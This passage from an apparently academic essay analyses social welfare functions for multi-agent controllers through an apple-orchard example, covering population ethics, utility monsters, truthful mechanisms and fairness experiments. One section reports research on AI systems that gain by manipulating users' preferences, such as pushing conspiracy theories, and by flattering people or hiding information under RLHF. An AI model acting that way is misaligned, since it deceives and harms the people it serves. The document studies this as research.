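Counting ten kinds of apple as ten goals is a designer's mistake, but a controller that optimises hard enough can find similar distortions by itself. The controller that burned apples to lower the Gini coefficient still used true returns for a fixed group. The score can also rise because the group changed, because the agents came to want something easier to provide, or because someone reported a false return.

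### Removing agents

Suppose policy B is in force and the controller removes agent 3, which has the least, either by refusing it entry or by leaving it out of the statistics. The other two agents keep what they had.

| Measure | B (16, 12, 8) | Agent 3 removed (16, 12) | Agent 3 counted as zero (16, 12, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 36 | 28 | 28 |
| Mean | 12 | 14 | 9.3 |
| Lowest return | 8 | 12 | 0 |
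| Geometric mean | 11.5 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 1 − Gini | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Removing agent 3 improves every measure except the sum. The table uses the geometric mean because the plain product can't compare groups of different sizes, since the result depends on the unit. When agent 3 is removed, the product falls from 1,536 to 192 if we count in apples, but rises from 1.54 to 1.92 if we count in kilograms and an apple weighs 0.1 kg.

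The alpha family has a worse problem when $\alpha$ is above 1 and the designer adds up the terms without converting them to a power mean. At $\alpha = 2$, welfare is $-\sum_i 1/R_i$. Removing agent 3 raises welfare from −0.27 to −0.15, and removing every agent raises it to its maximum of zero. Heitzig and Potham's formula for human power has the same form, so the formula is safe only if people who die or leave stay in the calculation.

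Philosophers know this problem as an objection to average utilitarianism, which seems to recommend killing anyone less happy than average. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, showed that the objection depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose agent 1 collects 3 apples per step for ten steps and agent 2 collects 1. If we average over the agents in play at each step and then add up the steps, the score is 20, and removing agent 2 after five steps raises it to 25. If we instead add up each agent's apples over the episode and then average, the score is also 20, but removing agent 2 lowers it to 17.5, because agent 2 is still counted, with only 5 apples. In the apple game, where agents knock one another out of play, a successful hit could therefore raise the score under the first method.

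Averaging over whole lives still discourages adding anyone below the average. In Hurka's example, past lives contained 100,000 units of happiness each and future lives would contain 90,000. The average is then highest if people stop having children, although their children would be very happy.

When agents join and leave at different times, a score can rise because an agent leaves early, even if that agent is worse off. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, compares two people. One lives to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 90, and the other can either live to 80 with a well-being of 50 or die at 70 with 48. If each person's lifetime well-being counts towards the average in every year they are alive, the yearly averages add up to 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if they die at 70, so the early death counts as an improvement. Grill avoids this by counting each life once, in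 the year it begins. A designer can do the same by assigning each agent's whole return to the group of agents that started at the same time.

The simplest repair is to fix the list of agents before the controller acts and give absent agents a return of zero. The last column of the table shows that every measure then falls when agent 3 disappears. But if returns can be negative, an absent agent can score higher than a present one. For example, three drivers who each lose a point per minute might have returns of −5, −10 and −30. A controller that turns the third driver away raises the sum from −45 to −15, even if that driver stays on the list with a return of zero. The designer can prevent this by giving absent agents the worst return that a present agent could have.

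That rule can be too strict for people. Grill finds it plausible that an early death makes things better when all the time someone has left would be bad for them, though this doesn't mean that anyone should cause the death.

### Adding agents

The sum has the opposite weakness. Policy C gives three agents 10 apples each, for a total of 30. A controller that could create agents would score higher with 301 agents that get a tenth of an apple each, for a total of 30.1.

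Parfit called the general form of this result the repugnant conclusion. Under the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016) compares the larger population's total welfare to a great mass of milk in a heap of bottles that each hold one drop.

The zero point also matters when the size of the group can change, although it doesn't affect how the sum ranks policies for a fixed group. If every agent gets one extra point for existing, policy C's total rises by 3 and the crowd's by 301. A designer who uses the sum to compare groups of different sizes therefore has to decide the minimum return that makes an agent's existence worthwhile.

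Rejecting the sum doesn't remove the problem, because another argument leads to the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets it out in steps, which we can follow with apples:

1. Start with three agents at 10. Adding three more at 4, without affecting the first three, doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. Moving all six agents to 8 raises the total from 42 to 48 and makes everyone equal, so it seems to be an improvement.
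3. Six agents at 8 are therefore better than three at 10. Repeating the two steps leads to an enormous group with almost nothing each.

One way to avoid this is to subtract a critical level from each return before adding. With a level of 2 apples, policy C scores 24 and the crowd of 301 scores about −572. But adding thirty agents with 1 apple each would lower the score by 30, while adding one agent with a return of −20 would lower it by only 22. The controller would therefore rather create one miserable agent than thirty whose existence is mildly good. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Parfit thinks the name is unfair to people who hold the view, but he can't see how the view could be true.

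Another way is to let each additional good life count for less, up to some limit. Parfit objects that this can't apply to lives full of suffering, since one more such life is no less bad when there are already many. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction, notes that if only good lives count for less, a large population with many happy and few miserable members can go from good to bad just because both groups grow in proportion.

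Some theorists accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a large group of philosophers and economists argued that a theory can be adequate without avoiding it.

Fixing the list of agents in advance helps less with creation than it did with removal. If the list has a place for every agent the controller could create, and empty places count as zero, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, so it also favours the crowd. If the list contains only the agents who exist at the start, the score ignores the returns of any agents created later, whether happy or miserable. The controller could then raise the score by creating an agent with a return of −50 to pick one more apple for agent 1. It is safer not to let the controller change the number of agents.

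### Making agents want less

A controller can also raise the score by changing what agents want instead of what they get. Suppose an agent's recorded return is the number of apples it gets divided by the number it wants. Agent 3 has 8 apples and wants 20, so its return is 0.4. The controller can raise this to 1 by giving it 12 more apples or by teaching it to want only 8.

People also adapt their own wants to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster recalls the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants sees no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, even though the fox thinks they are sour only because it can't have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. The foreword adds that if preferences adapted without limit, the aim of satisfying them would give us no guidance,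 because whatever we did would satisfy them.

Amartya Sen had a related worry that when people in lasting poverty learn to expect little, a satisfaction survey can make them look better off than they are. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's account concerns only the process that changes the preference and doesn't rely on an objective idea of well-being. Sen preferred to measure capability, which is what people are able to do and be, so lowering their hopes doesn't raise it.

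Every welfare function discussed here that satisfies the Pareto principle is open to this kind of manipulation, because each one rises when a recorded return rises. The functions differ in whose wants they give the controller an incentive to change. Under maximin, the controller would start with the worst-off agent.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI systems that serve people can have an incentive to change what those people want. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first time scores −100 by his original preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later time scores +100 by his new preferences. Over any run of more than two steps, always showing him conspiracy theories maximises his total satisfaction, as measured at each step by the preferences he has then.

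Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score such a system and find a flaw in each:

| Preferences used for scoring | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | rewards changing Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | ignores all earlier objections, so even one step of manipulation can pay |
| Those the person had at the start | can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
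| Those the person would have had without the system | can't reward helping people to develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | may allow little except doing nothing |
| Those at each moment, with no planning beyond the next step | still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | the designer has to choose the set |
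| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | may allow only doing nothing |

Scoring by a person's initial preferences can still reward a system for changing the person, even though changing their mind can't change the standard. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. They also liken standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to scoring by final preferences. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can raise its score by flattering them or hiding information.

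Two later proposals aim to limit the influence without forbidding it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) constrains what the system may do using people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference the system has induced isn't the same as flourishing, which it associates with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Both require someone to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation, the judgement that makes the eight scoring rules hard to choose between.

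This problem is easier to fix for artificial agents in a game. The designer can base the score on apples and prevent the controller from changing the reward function. The score then contains no information about how much the apples matter to each agent, which is acceptable if they matter equally to all agents.

### Agents with enormous stakes

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose. Maximising total utility would then mean giving them everything. Suppose three agents share 36 apples, and agent 1 gets 1,000 points per apple while the others get 1. Each member of the alpha family divides the apples as follows:

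| $\alpha$ | Apples for agent 1 | Apples for each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 35.9 | 0.04 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 17.7 |
| no limit (maximin) | 0.02 | 18.0 |

The utility monster is a problem for welfare functions with $\alpha$ below 1. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the agent that benefits least from each apple gets the most apples, just as the agent in the barren part of the orchard got the most help.

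If the designer simply wrote 1,000 into one agent's reward function, the sum reflects a mistake that rescaling the rewards corrects. Nozick's case is harder because the monster's gains are real. A utilitarian can accept the conclusion, or doubt that we can imagine such a being. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the second reply harder to defend by arguing that conscious software could run thousands of times faster than a human brain, enjoy more intense pleasures and need far fewer resources. For example, the energy that supports one human for a month might support ten digital minds for a year.

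They also describe minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. A controller that counts satisfied preferences could raise the total without limit by copying such a mind. This combines two problems, since the preferences are easy to satisfy and the population can grow.

Giving each agent's preferences equal influence mostly rules out monsters that win through the strength of their preferences. But Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then get as much weight as a complex mind. Equal influence also doesn't stop an agent from gaining by copying itself. If agent 1 makes seven copies of itself, maximizing the Nash product gives the eight of them 28.8 of the 36 apples, up from 12 for agent 1 alone. Maximin gives the same result if all the agents benefit equally from apples.

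### Reporting false returns

So far, the controller has known every agent's return. Now take the entries in the orchard table as benefits that only the agents know and have to report. Under each of the three main welfare functions, one agent can gain by lying while the others are honest:

| Welfare function | Choice if all are honest | False report | New choice | Liar's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
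| Sum | A | agent 3 reports 25 for C, not 10 | C | 3 → 10 |
| Nash product | B | agent 3 reports 5 for B, not 8 | C | 8 → 10 |
| Maximin | C | agent 1 reports 7 for C, not 10 | B | 10 → 16 |

Under the sum, agent 3 gains by overstating its returns, which raises C's reported total to 45, above A's 42. Under maximin, agent 1 gains by understating its returns, which lowers C's reported minimum to 7, so B wins with 8. Agent 1 can do even better by claiming to get only 2 under every policy except A. Then A has the highest reported minimum, 3, and agent 1 gets 30. An agent can't change which policy has the highest product by multiplying all its returns by the same positive number, but it can by lying about its return under one policy.

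Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, find the same incentive to misreport when several groups jointly train one language model. The developer maximises the sum of the groups' reported values, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. They prove that a group that gives every output some positive value, but values some more than others, can always gain by reporting a lower value for its least favourite output.

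In experiments with Llama 2, a language model from 2023, one group wanted harmless answers and another wanted humorous ones. The developer chose among mixtures of models trained for each aim. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's.

### Payments that reward honesty

If agents can make payments, the controller can remove the incentive to lie under the sum. The economist Theodore Groves gave the general form of these payments, and the best-known version also carries the names of William Vickrey and Edward Clarke. Each agent pays for the loss its report causes to the others. Let $\hat v_j(x)$ be agent $j$'s reported benefit from policy $x$, and let $x^*$ be the policy with the highest reported sum. Agent $i$ pays

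$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the most the others could have had if agent $i$'s report didn't count, and agent $i$ can't affect it. After the payment, agent $i$ is left with

$$v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*) - \text{a constant},$$

where $v_i$ is its true benefit. The controller chooses $x^*$ to maximise the same expression with $\hat v_i$ in place of $v_i$. An honest report therefore makes the controller maximise exactly what agent $i$ wants, whatever the others report.

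In the orchard, the controller chooses A when all agents report honestly. Without agent 1's report, it would choose B or C, either of which gives agents 2 and 3 a total of 20. They get 12 under A, so agent 1 pays the difference of 8 and keeps 22. Agents 2 and 3 pay nothing, because the controller would still choose A if either one's report were removed. If agent 3 instead reports 25 for C, the controller switches from A to C. Agent 3 then gets 10 but pays 19, the amount the other two lose from the switch, so it ends up with −9 instead of 3.

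Sun and colleagues adapt these payments to their training problem, and with them, honest reporting gave the best result in their experiments. Computing the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group, because the developer has to find the best model without that group. Using versions of the model saved during the main run needs less computation but doesn't guarantee that honesty is best. If the developer's estimates of the reported values are off by at most $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by lying under the exact payments.

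The payments also reduce what the agents keep. In the orchard, the three agents have 34 in total after agent 1 pays 8, which is less than the 36 they would have under B. Whether those 8 points are a loss depends on what the controller does with them. It can't simply give them to agents 2 and 3, because agent 3 would then gain by overstating its value for C. If it reported 12 instead of 10, A would still win, but agent 1's payment would rise from 8 to 10.

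Agents can also coordinate their lies. If agents 2 and 3 both report 40 for C, C wins, and neither report alone changes the outcome, so neither agent pays anything. They get 10 each, up from 9 and 3, while agent 1 gets 10, down from 22 after payment.

### Roberts's theorem

These payments work because the sum separates into one agent's benefit and everyone else's. Sun and colleagues note that the method doesn't extend to the Nash product or maximin. In 1979, the economist Kevin Roberts proved that, under broad conditions, no other payments would help. Debasis Mishra and Arunava Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give a formal statement. Suppose that

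- agents can make or receive payments, and a unit of payment is always worth one unit of benefit,
- there are at least three possible outcomes, and each of them wins for some set of reports,
- an agent's value for each outcome can be any real number.

If honesty is always every agent's best strategy, the rule must choose an outcome $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \lambda_i v_i(a) - \kappa(a),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are not negative and not all zero, and $\kappa(a)$ is a fixed handicap for each outcome. The designer has to set both before seeing the reports. In the orchard, counting agent 3's benefits three times would select B, and counting them five times would select C. But the controller can't give extra weight to whichever agent reports the least, which is what maximin and the rank-weighted sums do. If the rule also has to treat agents and outcomes alike, only the plain sum remains.

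This is an argument for the sum that doesn't depend on Harsanyi's premises, but it concerns what a controller can find out, not what is good. A designer who can observe returns directly doesn't need it. The theorem also has several assumptions that a designer might avoid:

- **Payments.** Without them, the options are even narrower. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then leaves only dictatorship when at least three outcomes can win and agents can rank them in any order.
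- **Three outcomes.** With only two, majority voting is honest, because nobody can gain by voting for the outcome they like less. It ignores the size of gains, so it isn't a weighted sum of benefits.
- **Exact honesty.** *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines a weaker standard, under which people who label training data may gain a little by misreporting, up to a fixed limit.
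- **The value of money.** *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the result to some cases where payments don't translate one for one into benefit. Under two further conditions, that nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy, the rule must maximise a weighted sum of what agents are willing to pay, minus the handicaps. A rich agent may be willing to pay more for the same benefit, so this sum can favour the rich.

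The assumption that values can be any numbers matters most for allocation problems. Mishra and Sen give an example in which values lie between 0 and 1 and an honest rule isn't a weighted sum. They also prove that there are no such exceptions if the rule treats all outcomes alike and each agent's values can be anything in an open interval. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (2017) notes that most interesting problems restrict values further, and that in some auctions other honest rules do better than any weighted sum.

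Dividing apples shows how much such a restriction can change. Suppose everyone knows that agent $i$ gets a benefit of $s_i$ per apple and cares only about its own apples, so $s_i$ is the only secret. An agent that reports $s$ gets $x$ apples and pays $p$, and one that reports $s'$ gets $x'$ and pays $p'$. Honesty is best for both if

$$s x - p \ge s x' - p' \quad\text{and}\quad s' x' - p' \ge s' x - p.$$

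Adding the two conditions gives $(s - s')(x - x') \ge 0$, so an agent must never get fewer apples for reporting a higher benefit per apple. Roger Myerson showed that whenever a rule meets this condition, some payments make honesty each agent's best strategy. The alpha family divides apples as it divided the hours of help earlier, in proportion to $s_i^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, an agent's share rises with its reported benefit, so such payments exist. At $\alpha = 1$, the shares don't depend on the reports, and no payments are needed. Above 1, and under maximin, an agent gets more apples by reporting a lower benefit, so no payments can make honesty its best strategy.

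## Whether equality costs total return

Suppose the controller does know every agent's true return. In the orchard, choosing B over A makes the returns more equal but loses 6 of A's 42 apples, or 14%. Choosing C loses 12 apples, or 29%. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, named this share the price of fairness:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{highest possible total} - \text{total under the fairer objective}}{\text{highest possible total}} .$$

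If the controller optimises perfectly, no objective can give a higher total return than maximising the sum, because the controller chooses from the same policies whatever its objective, and maximising the sum selects a policy with the highest total. An objective that favours equality can give the same total, for example when agents divide a fixed number of apples and every apple is worth the same to everyone.

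### The worst case

Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how high the price can be for proportional fairness, which maximises the Nash product, and for maximin. They assume that no return is negative, that the possible lists of returns form a bounded, convex set, and that every agent could get the same maximum return if the controller favoured it. For $n$ agents, the price is then at most

$$1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\ \text{ for proportional fairness,} \qquad 1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ for maximin.}$$

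The second limit is exact for any number of agents, but the first is exact only when $\sqrt n$ is a whole number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact limit for the other cases.

| Agents | Proportional fairness (2011) | Proportional fairness (exact) | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
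| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The formula for proportional fairness follows from Kelly's test. Scale the returns so that each agent's maximum is 1, and let $p_i$ be agent $i$'s return under proportional fairness. Kelly's test then limits every possible list of returns:

$$\sum_i \frac{R_i}{n\,p_i} \le 1 .$$

In the worst case, the controller that maximises the sum gives a return of 1 to $m$ agents and nothing to the rest. The limit allows this if each of the $m$ agents has $p_i = m/n$. Every other agent has at least $1/n$, by the guarantee described earlier. Proportional fairness therefore keeps at least this share of the highest total:

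$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(m\cdot\frac{m}{n} + (n-m)\cdot\frac1n\Big) = \frac{m}{n}+\frac1m-\frac1n .$$

The share is smallest at $m=\sqrt n$, which gives the formula. With ten agents, $\sqrt{10}$ isn't a whole number, so the worst case is $m=3$.

For small groups, the true limits are much lower than the guarantee of $1/n$ alone implies, which would allow a loss of 50% for two agents and 90% for ten. The true limits are also easy to reach, and the earlier network with two links exactly meets those for three agents. Its total was 2 under the sum, 1.67 under proportional fairness (a loss of 16.7%) and 1.5 under maximin (a loss of 25%).

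In these results, Bertsimas and colleagues use maximin in a special sense. They divide each agent's return by the most that agent could get, then maximise the lowest of these fractions. Among the four orchard policies, this selects B instead of C, because agent 1 gets 53% of its maximum under B but only 33% under C.

### When the limits don't apply

The price of fairness can be much higher if agents' maximum returns differ. In the utility-monster example, three agents shared 36 apples, and agent 1 got 1,000 points per apple while the others got 1. The highest possible total is 36,000 points. The Nash product gives each agent 12 apples, for a total of 12,024, which is a loss of 67%, compared with at most 16.7% when the maximums are equal. Maximin applied to the raw points leaves a total of about 54, a loss of more than 99.8%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* proves that the price is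 highest in cases like this, where one agent has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones.

Such a loss matters only if the units are comparable, and like any ratio of totals, the price also depends on where zero lies.

If the set of achievable returns isn't convex, choosing equal returns can lose close to 100% of the total, even with two agents. Bertsimas and colleagues imagine a controller that can give everything to one agent, for returns of 1 and 0, or split the resource so inefficiently that each agent gets a tiny return. If the split gives each agent 0.01, choosing it loses 98% of the total. Tossing a fair coin for the whole resource instead gives each agent an expected return of 0.5, so the expected total is still 1.

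All of these figures are worst cases. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites earlier work that found only a small price of fairness in a standard model of kidney exchange. The highest total may also be politically unachievable. Bertsimas and colleagues note that researchers have designed air-traffic schedules to minimise the total cost of delays, but the vast majority remain unused, apparently because some airlines would lose out. If the policy with the highest total cannot be adopted, comparing a fair policy with it overstates the price of fairness.

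### Clean Up with seven agents

In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents trained on a fairer objective collected more in total than agents trained to maximise the total itself. Seven agents played Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. In one condition, every agent maximised the sum of all the agents' expected returns, and in the other, the sum of the logarithms of those returns, which is proportional fairness. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only the area around it.

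By the end of training, the agents with the fairer objective collected about 120 apples per episode, and all seven got similar amounts. The agents trained on the sum collected about 40. Only two of them learned to harvest, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. Their Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. It would be 0.71 if two agents shared all the apples equally, so those two probably harvested unequal amounts.

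This result is consistent with using the sum to measure welfare, since by that measure the policies that produced 120 apples are three times as good as the ones that produced 40. Agents trained on the sum could have used the better policies, because they had the same actions in the same game, but they didn't learn them. A designer who cares only about the total should therefore use the policies trained on the fairer objective.

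Xu and colleagues blame the credit-assignment problem described earlier. Their fairer objective reduces this problem through the way it weights rewards. Let $A_j$ be how much better than expected an action turns out for agent $j$, and let $V_j$ be agent $j$'s expected return at the start of the episode. The learning signals are then

$$\text{sum: } \sum_j A_j \qquad\qquad \text{proportional fairness: } \sum_j \frac{A_j}{V_j} .$$

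Suppose agent 5 expects 1 apple and agent 2 expects 20. Under the sum, an extra apple counts the same for either agent, so random changes in agent 2's harvest can easily hide the effect of agent 5's first attempts at picking. Under proportional fairness, an extra apple for agent 5 counts twenty times as much as one for agent 2, so agents that expect almost no apples get a stronger push to start harvesting.

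A second result from Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. They varied the weight that each agent gave to the logarithms of the others' returns, and 0.7 worked best. A weight of 1, which gave all the agents the same objective, produced the lowest total and the highest inequality, although the Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every weight. So even for the fairer objective, giving every agent the group's objective wasn't the best way to train them. They compared the sum with proportional fairness only at full weight, so agents trained on the sum might also have done better with a lower weight on the others' returns.

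The game also allowed an equal division with little loss of total return. Xu and colleagues say that seven agents were too few to make apples scarce, and they suggest testing more agents with slower regrowth. When apples are plentiful, an idle agent that starts picking takes little from the others, so the total can be high and the division equal. This might not hold if apples were scarcer.

The evidence comes from this one game. The researchers kept episodes to 100 steps so that starting positions would matter, and they trained for 300,000 steps. They have no proof that their method converges. Their better-performing algorithm also uses the fairer signal in a standard training method, with no proof that the method's usual guarantee of improvement still holds. They suggest trying newer algorithms for the sum as well, which could narrow or close the gap.

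### A planner for people who can keep the money

In Clean Up, the controller was the training process. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate planner to maximise the total return of human players. In their game, a pool starts with 200 coins. Each round, the planner divides some or all of the pool among four players, who can return coins or keep them. Returned coins grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can't hold more than 200. The game ends if the pool runs out.

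When the planner hands out a full pool, the players need to return 1/1.4 of it, or about 143 coins, to refill it. They can then keep about 57 coins between them in every round. But each player earns more in the current round by keeping all the coins they receive.

The researchers compared the planner with simple rules that mix equal shares and shares in proportion to what players returned. If the pool holds $P$ coins and player $i$ returned $c_i$ in the previous round, player $i$ receives

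$$w\,\frac{P}{4} + (1-w)\,P\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} .$$

With $w=1$, everyone gets an equal share, so a player can keep everything and still receive a share of what the others return. With $w=0$, a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and receive nothing from then on.

The planner learned by playing with neural networks trained to imitate people, as in the voting experiments described earlier. For this planner, the networks were trained on several hundred recorded games. Then 640 new people played in groups of four for 40 rounds, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Forty groups played under each rule.

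| Rule | Total kept by the players | Gini coefficient of their gains | Games that lasted 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | lowest | about 0.1 | 5%, all with four active players |
| Half and half | low | about 0.1 | 30%, all with four active players |
| Proportional shares | highest of the three simple rules | just under 0.4 | 60%, none with four active players |
| Learned planner | about 150% more than with proportional shares | just over 0.2 | 65%, more than half of them with four active players |

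Among the three simple rules, the one with the highest total return was also the most unequal, so equality seems to reduce the total a great deal. But the first two rules had low Gini coefficients mainly because most of their games collapsed and left everybody with little, as in policy D. The planner achieved a higher total and less inequality than the proportional rule, although its training rewarded only the total.

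The planner's results depend on how people respond. If every player always returned the same fixed fraction, the total would be the same however the planner divided the pool. The planner learned to divide a large pool roughly equally and to favour generous players when the pool was small. When a player kept everything, the planner usually excluded them for only one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer.

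Bringing players back can raise the total because the pool has a maximum size. Under the proportional rule, the remaining players are those who return a lot, and they may return more than a full pool can hold. For example, if a single player receives 200 coins and returns 160, the 160 coins grow to 224, and the 24 coins above the maximum are lost. Players who keep more of what they receive can use coins that would otherwise be lost. Among games that lasted all 40 rounds, those with higher totals tended to be more equal under the planner but less equal under the proportional rule.

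### A simpler rule that players preferred

The preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, describes three further experiments. The researchers wrote a rule that imitates the planner by increasing the weight on equal shares as the pool $P$ grows: $w=(P/200)^{22}$. This weight is 1 when the pool is full, about 0.3 at 190 coins and 0.1 at 180, so the rule is close to proportional until the pool has nearly recovered. In the second experiment, the rule produced about the same total as the planner, with lower inequality.

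The researchers then retrained the planner on data from 453 more groups and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. This time the planner produced a higher total, but the simple rule still produced more equal outcomes. This tradeoff between equality and total return had not appeared in the comparison with the first, weaker planner.

Players clearly preferred the simple rule, even though they earned more in total under the retrained planner. They judged the rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they would rather have played with it again. Players had been told how the simple rule worked, so they may have preferred it as much for its clarity as for its equality.

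In the last experiment, groups played three games in a row with either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. The total rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. The planner's advantage therefore didn't depend on players being new to it.

### Language models that hand out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how language models trade off efficiency and equality without training them for the task. The model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns questions to twelve workers, which are smaller language models identified only by codes. Each of 63 sequences contains 50 questions that require factual research or mathematics. If a worker fails, the mayor can give the question to another, so a sequence takes about 100 rounds. Workers earn a commission for every assignment, whether or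 not they succeed.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of assignments, and efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. The overall score is based on their product. The mayor is prompted to be both fair and efficient, and sees the current Gini coefficient after each assignment.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
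| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Always the worker with the fewest assignments | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Workers with the best record | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, because they accept severe inequality for the sake of efficiency. All twenty models distributed work less equally than random choice did. But a controller maximizing only efficiency would have followed the rule in the last row, which was far more efficient than any of the models. GPT-5 High was only 14% more efficient than the rule that always picks the worker with the fewest assignments, and it scored less than half as high on equality. Both simple rules outscored every model overall, and random choice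 outscored fifteen of the twenty.

Much of the inequality therefore did little to increase efficiency, partly because the mayors relied on the workers' initial profiles, which listed their scores on general tests. The correlation between a worker's profile and its number of assignments was 0.80 for GPT-5 High and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. A mayor that keeps choosing workers with impressive profiles but moderate results makes the town less equal without making it much more productive.

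Shi and colleagues also changed the prompt in two ways. First, they told the mayors to give shorter reasons, which generally reduced equality. They interpret this as a shift towards efficiency, but their detailed figures are mixed. DeepSeek-V3's equality fell from 0.59 to about 0.45 with single-sentence answers, while its efficiency hardly changed. Hunyuan-TurboS became less equal, and its efficiency fell from 69 to 47.

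Second, they added threats, promises or moral appeals to the prompts of ten models. Threatening penalties for inequality and promising rewards for equality each raised equality by 0.08 on average, and lowered efficiency by about 6 and 7 points respectively. Appeals to social norms or to fairness as a value had less than half that effect on equality. Some models showed no trade-off. A promise of rewards made DeepSeek-V3-0324 both more equal and more efficient, so it had not been making the best use of its workers before.

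Unlike the orchard's, the benchmark's efficiency measure isn't the sum of the workers' returns. If workers benefit from being given assignments, a failed answer can raise their total return, because the mayor then gives the same question to someone else. The results therefore show how models balance output against an equal division of work, not whether they maximise the workers' total welfare. All twenty models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) instead compares how language models and people judge the fairness of a given division.

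### When the trade-off is real

In the orchard, moving from A to B lowers the total by 6 apples however well the controller optimises, because no policy on the list combines A's total with B's equality. A loss that comes from the available options in this way is likely to be large when helping one agent displaces several others, as in the network, or when some agents gain much more than others from the same resources.

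A designer can estimate how much total return fairness gives up by training some policies to maximise the sum and others for fairness, then comparing their totals. If the policies trained for fairness have the higher total, as in Clean Up, training on the sum has failed to find the best policy. If they have the lower total, that doesn't establish that fairness requires a lower total, because either training run may have fallen short. A better optimiser can change the estimate, as the retrained planner illustrates.

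Agents' responses can increase or reduce the total return lost by making outcomes more equal. In the trust game, bringing players back into the economy could raise the total. In the AI Economist, taxes that make incomes more equal also reduce the reward for working, which can lower the total. A planner that predicts these responses correctly and maximises the total will make outcomes more equal whenever doing so raises it. Someone who values equality for its own sake will want more equality than that planner produces, and will have to accept a lower total to get it.
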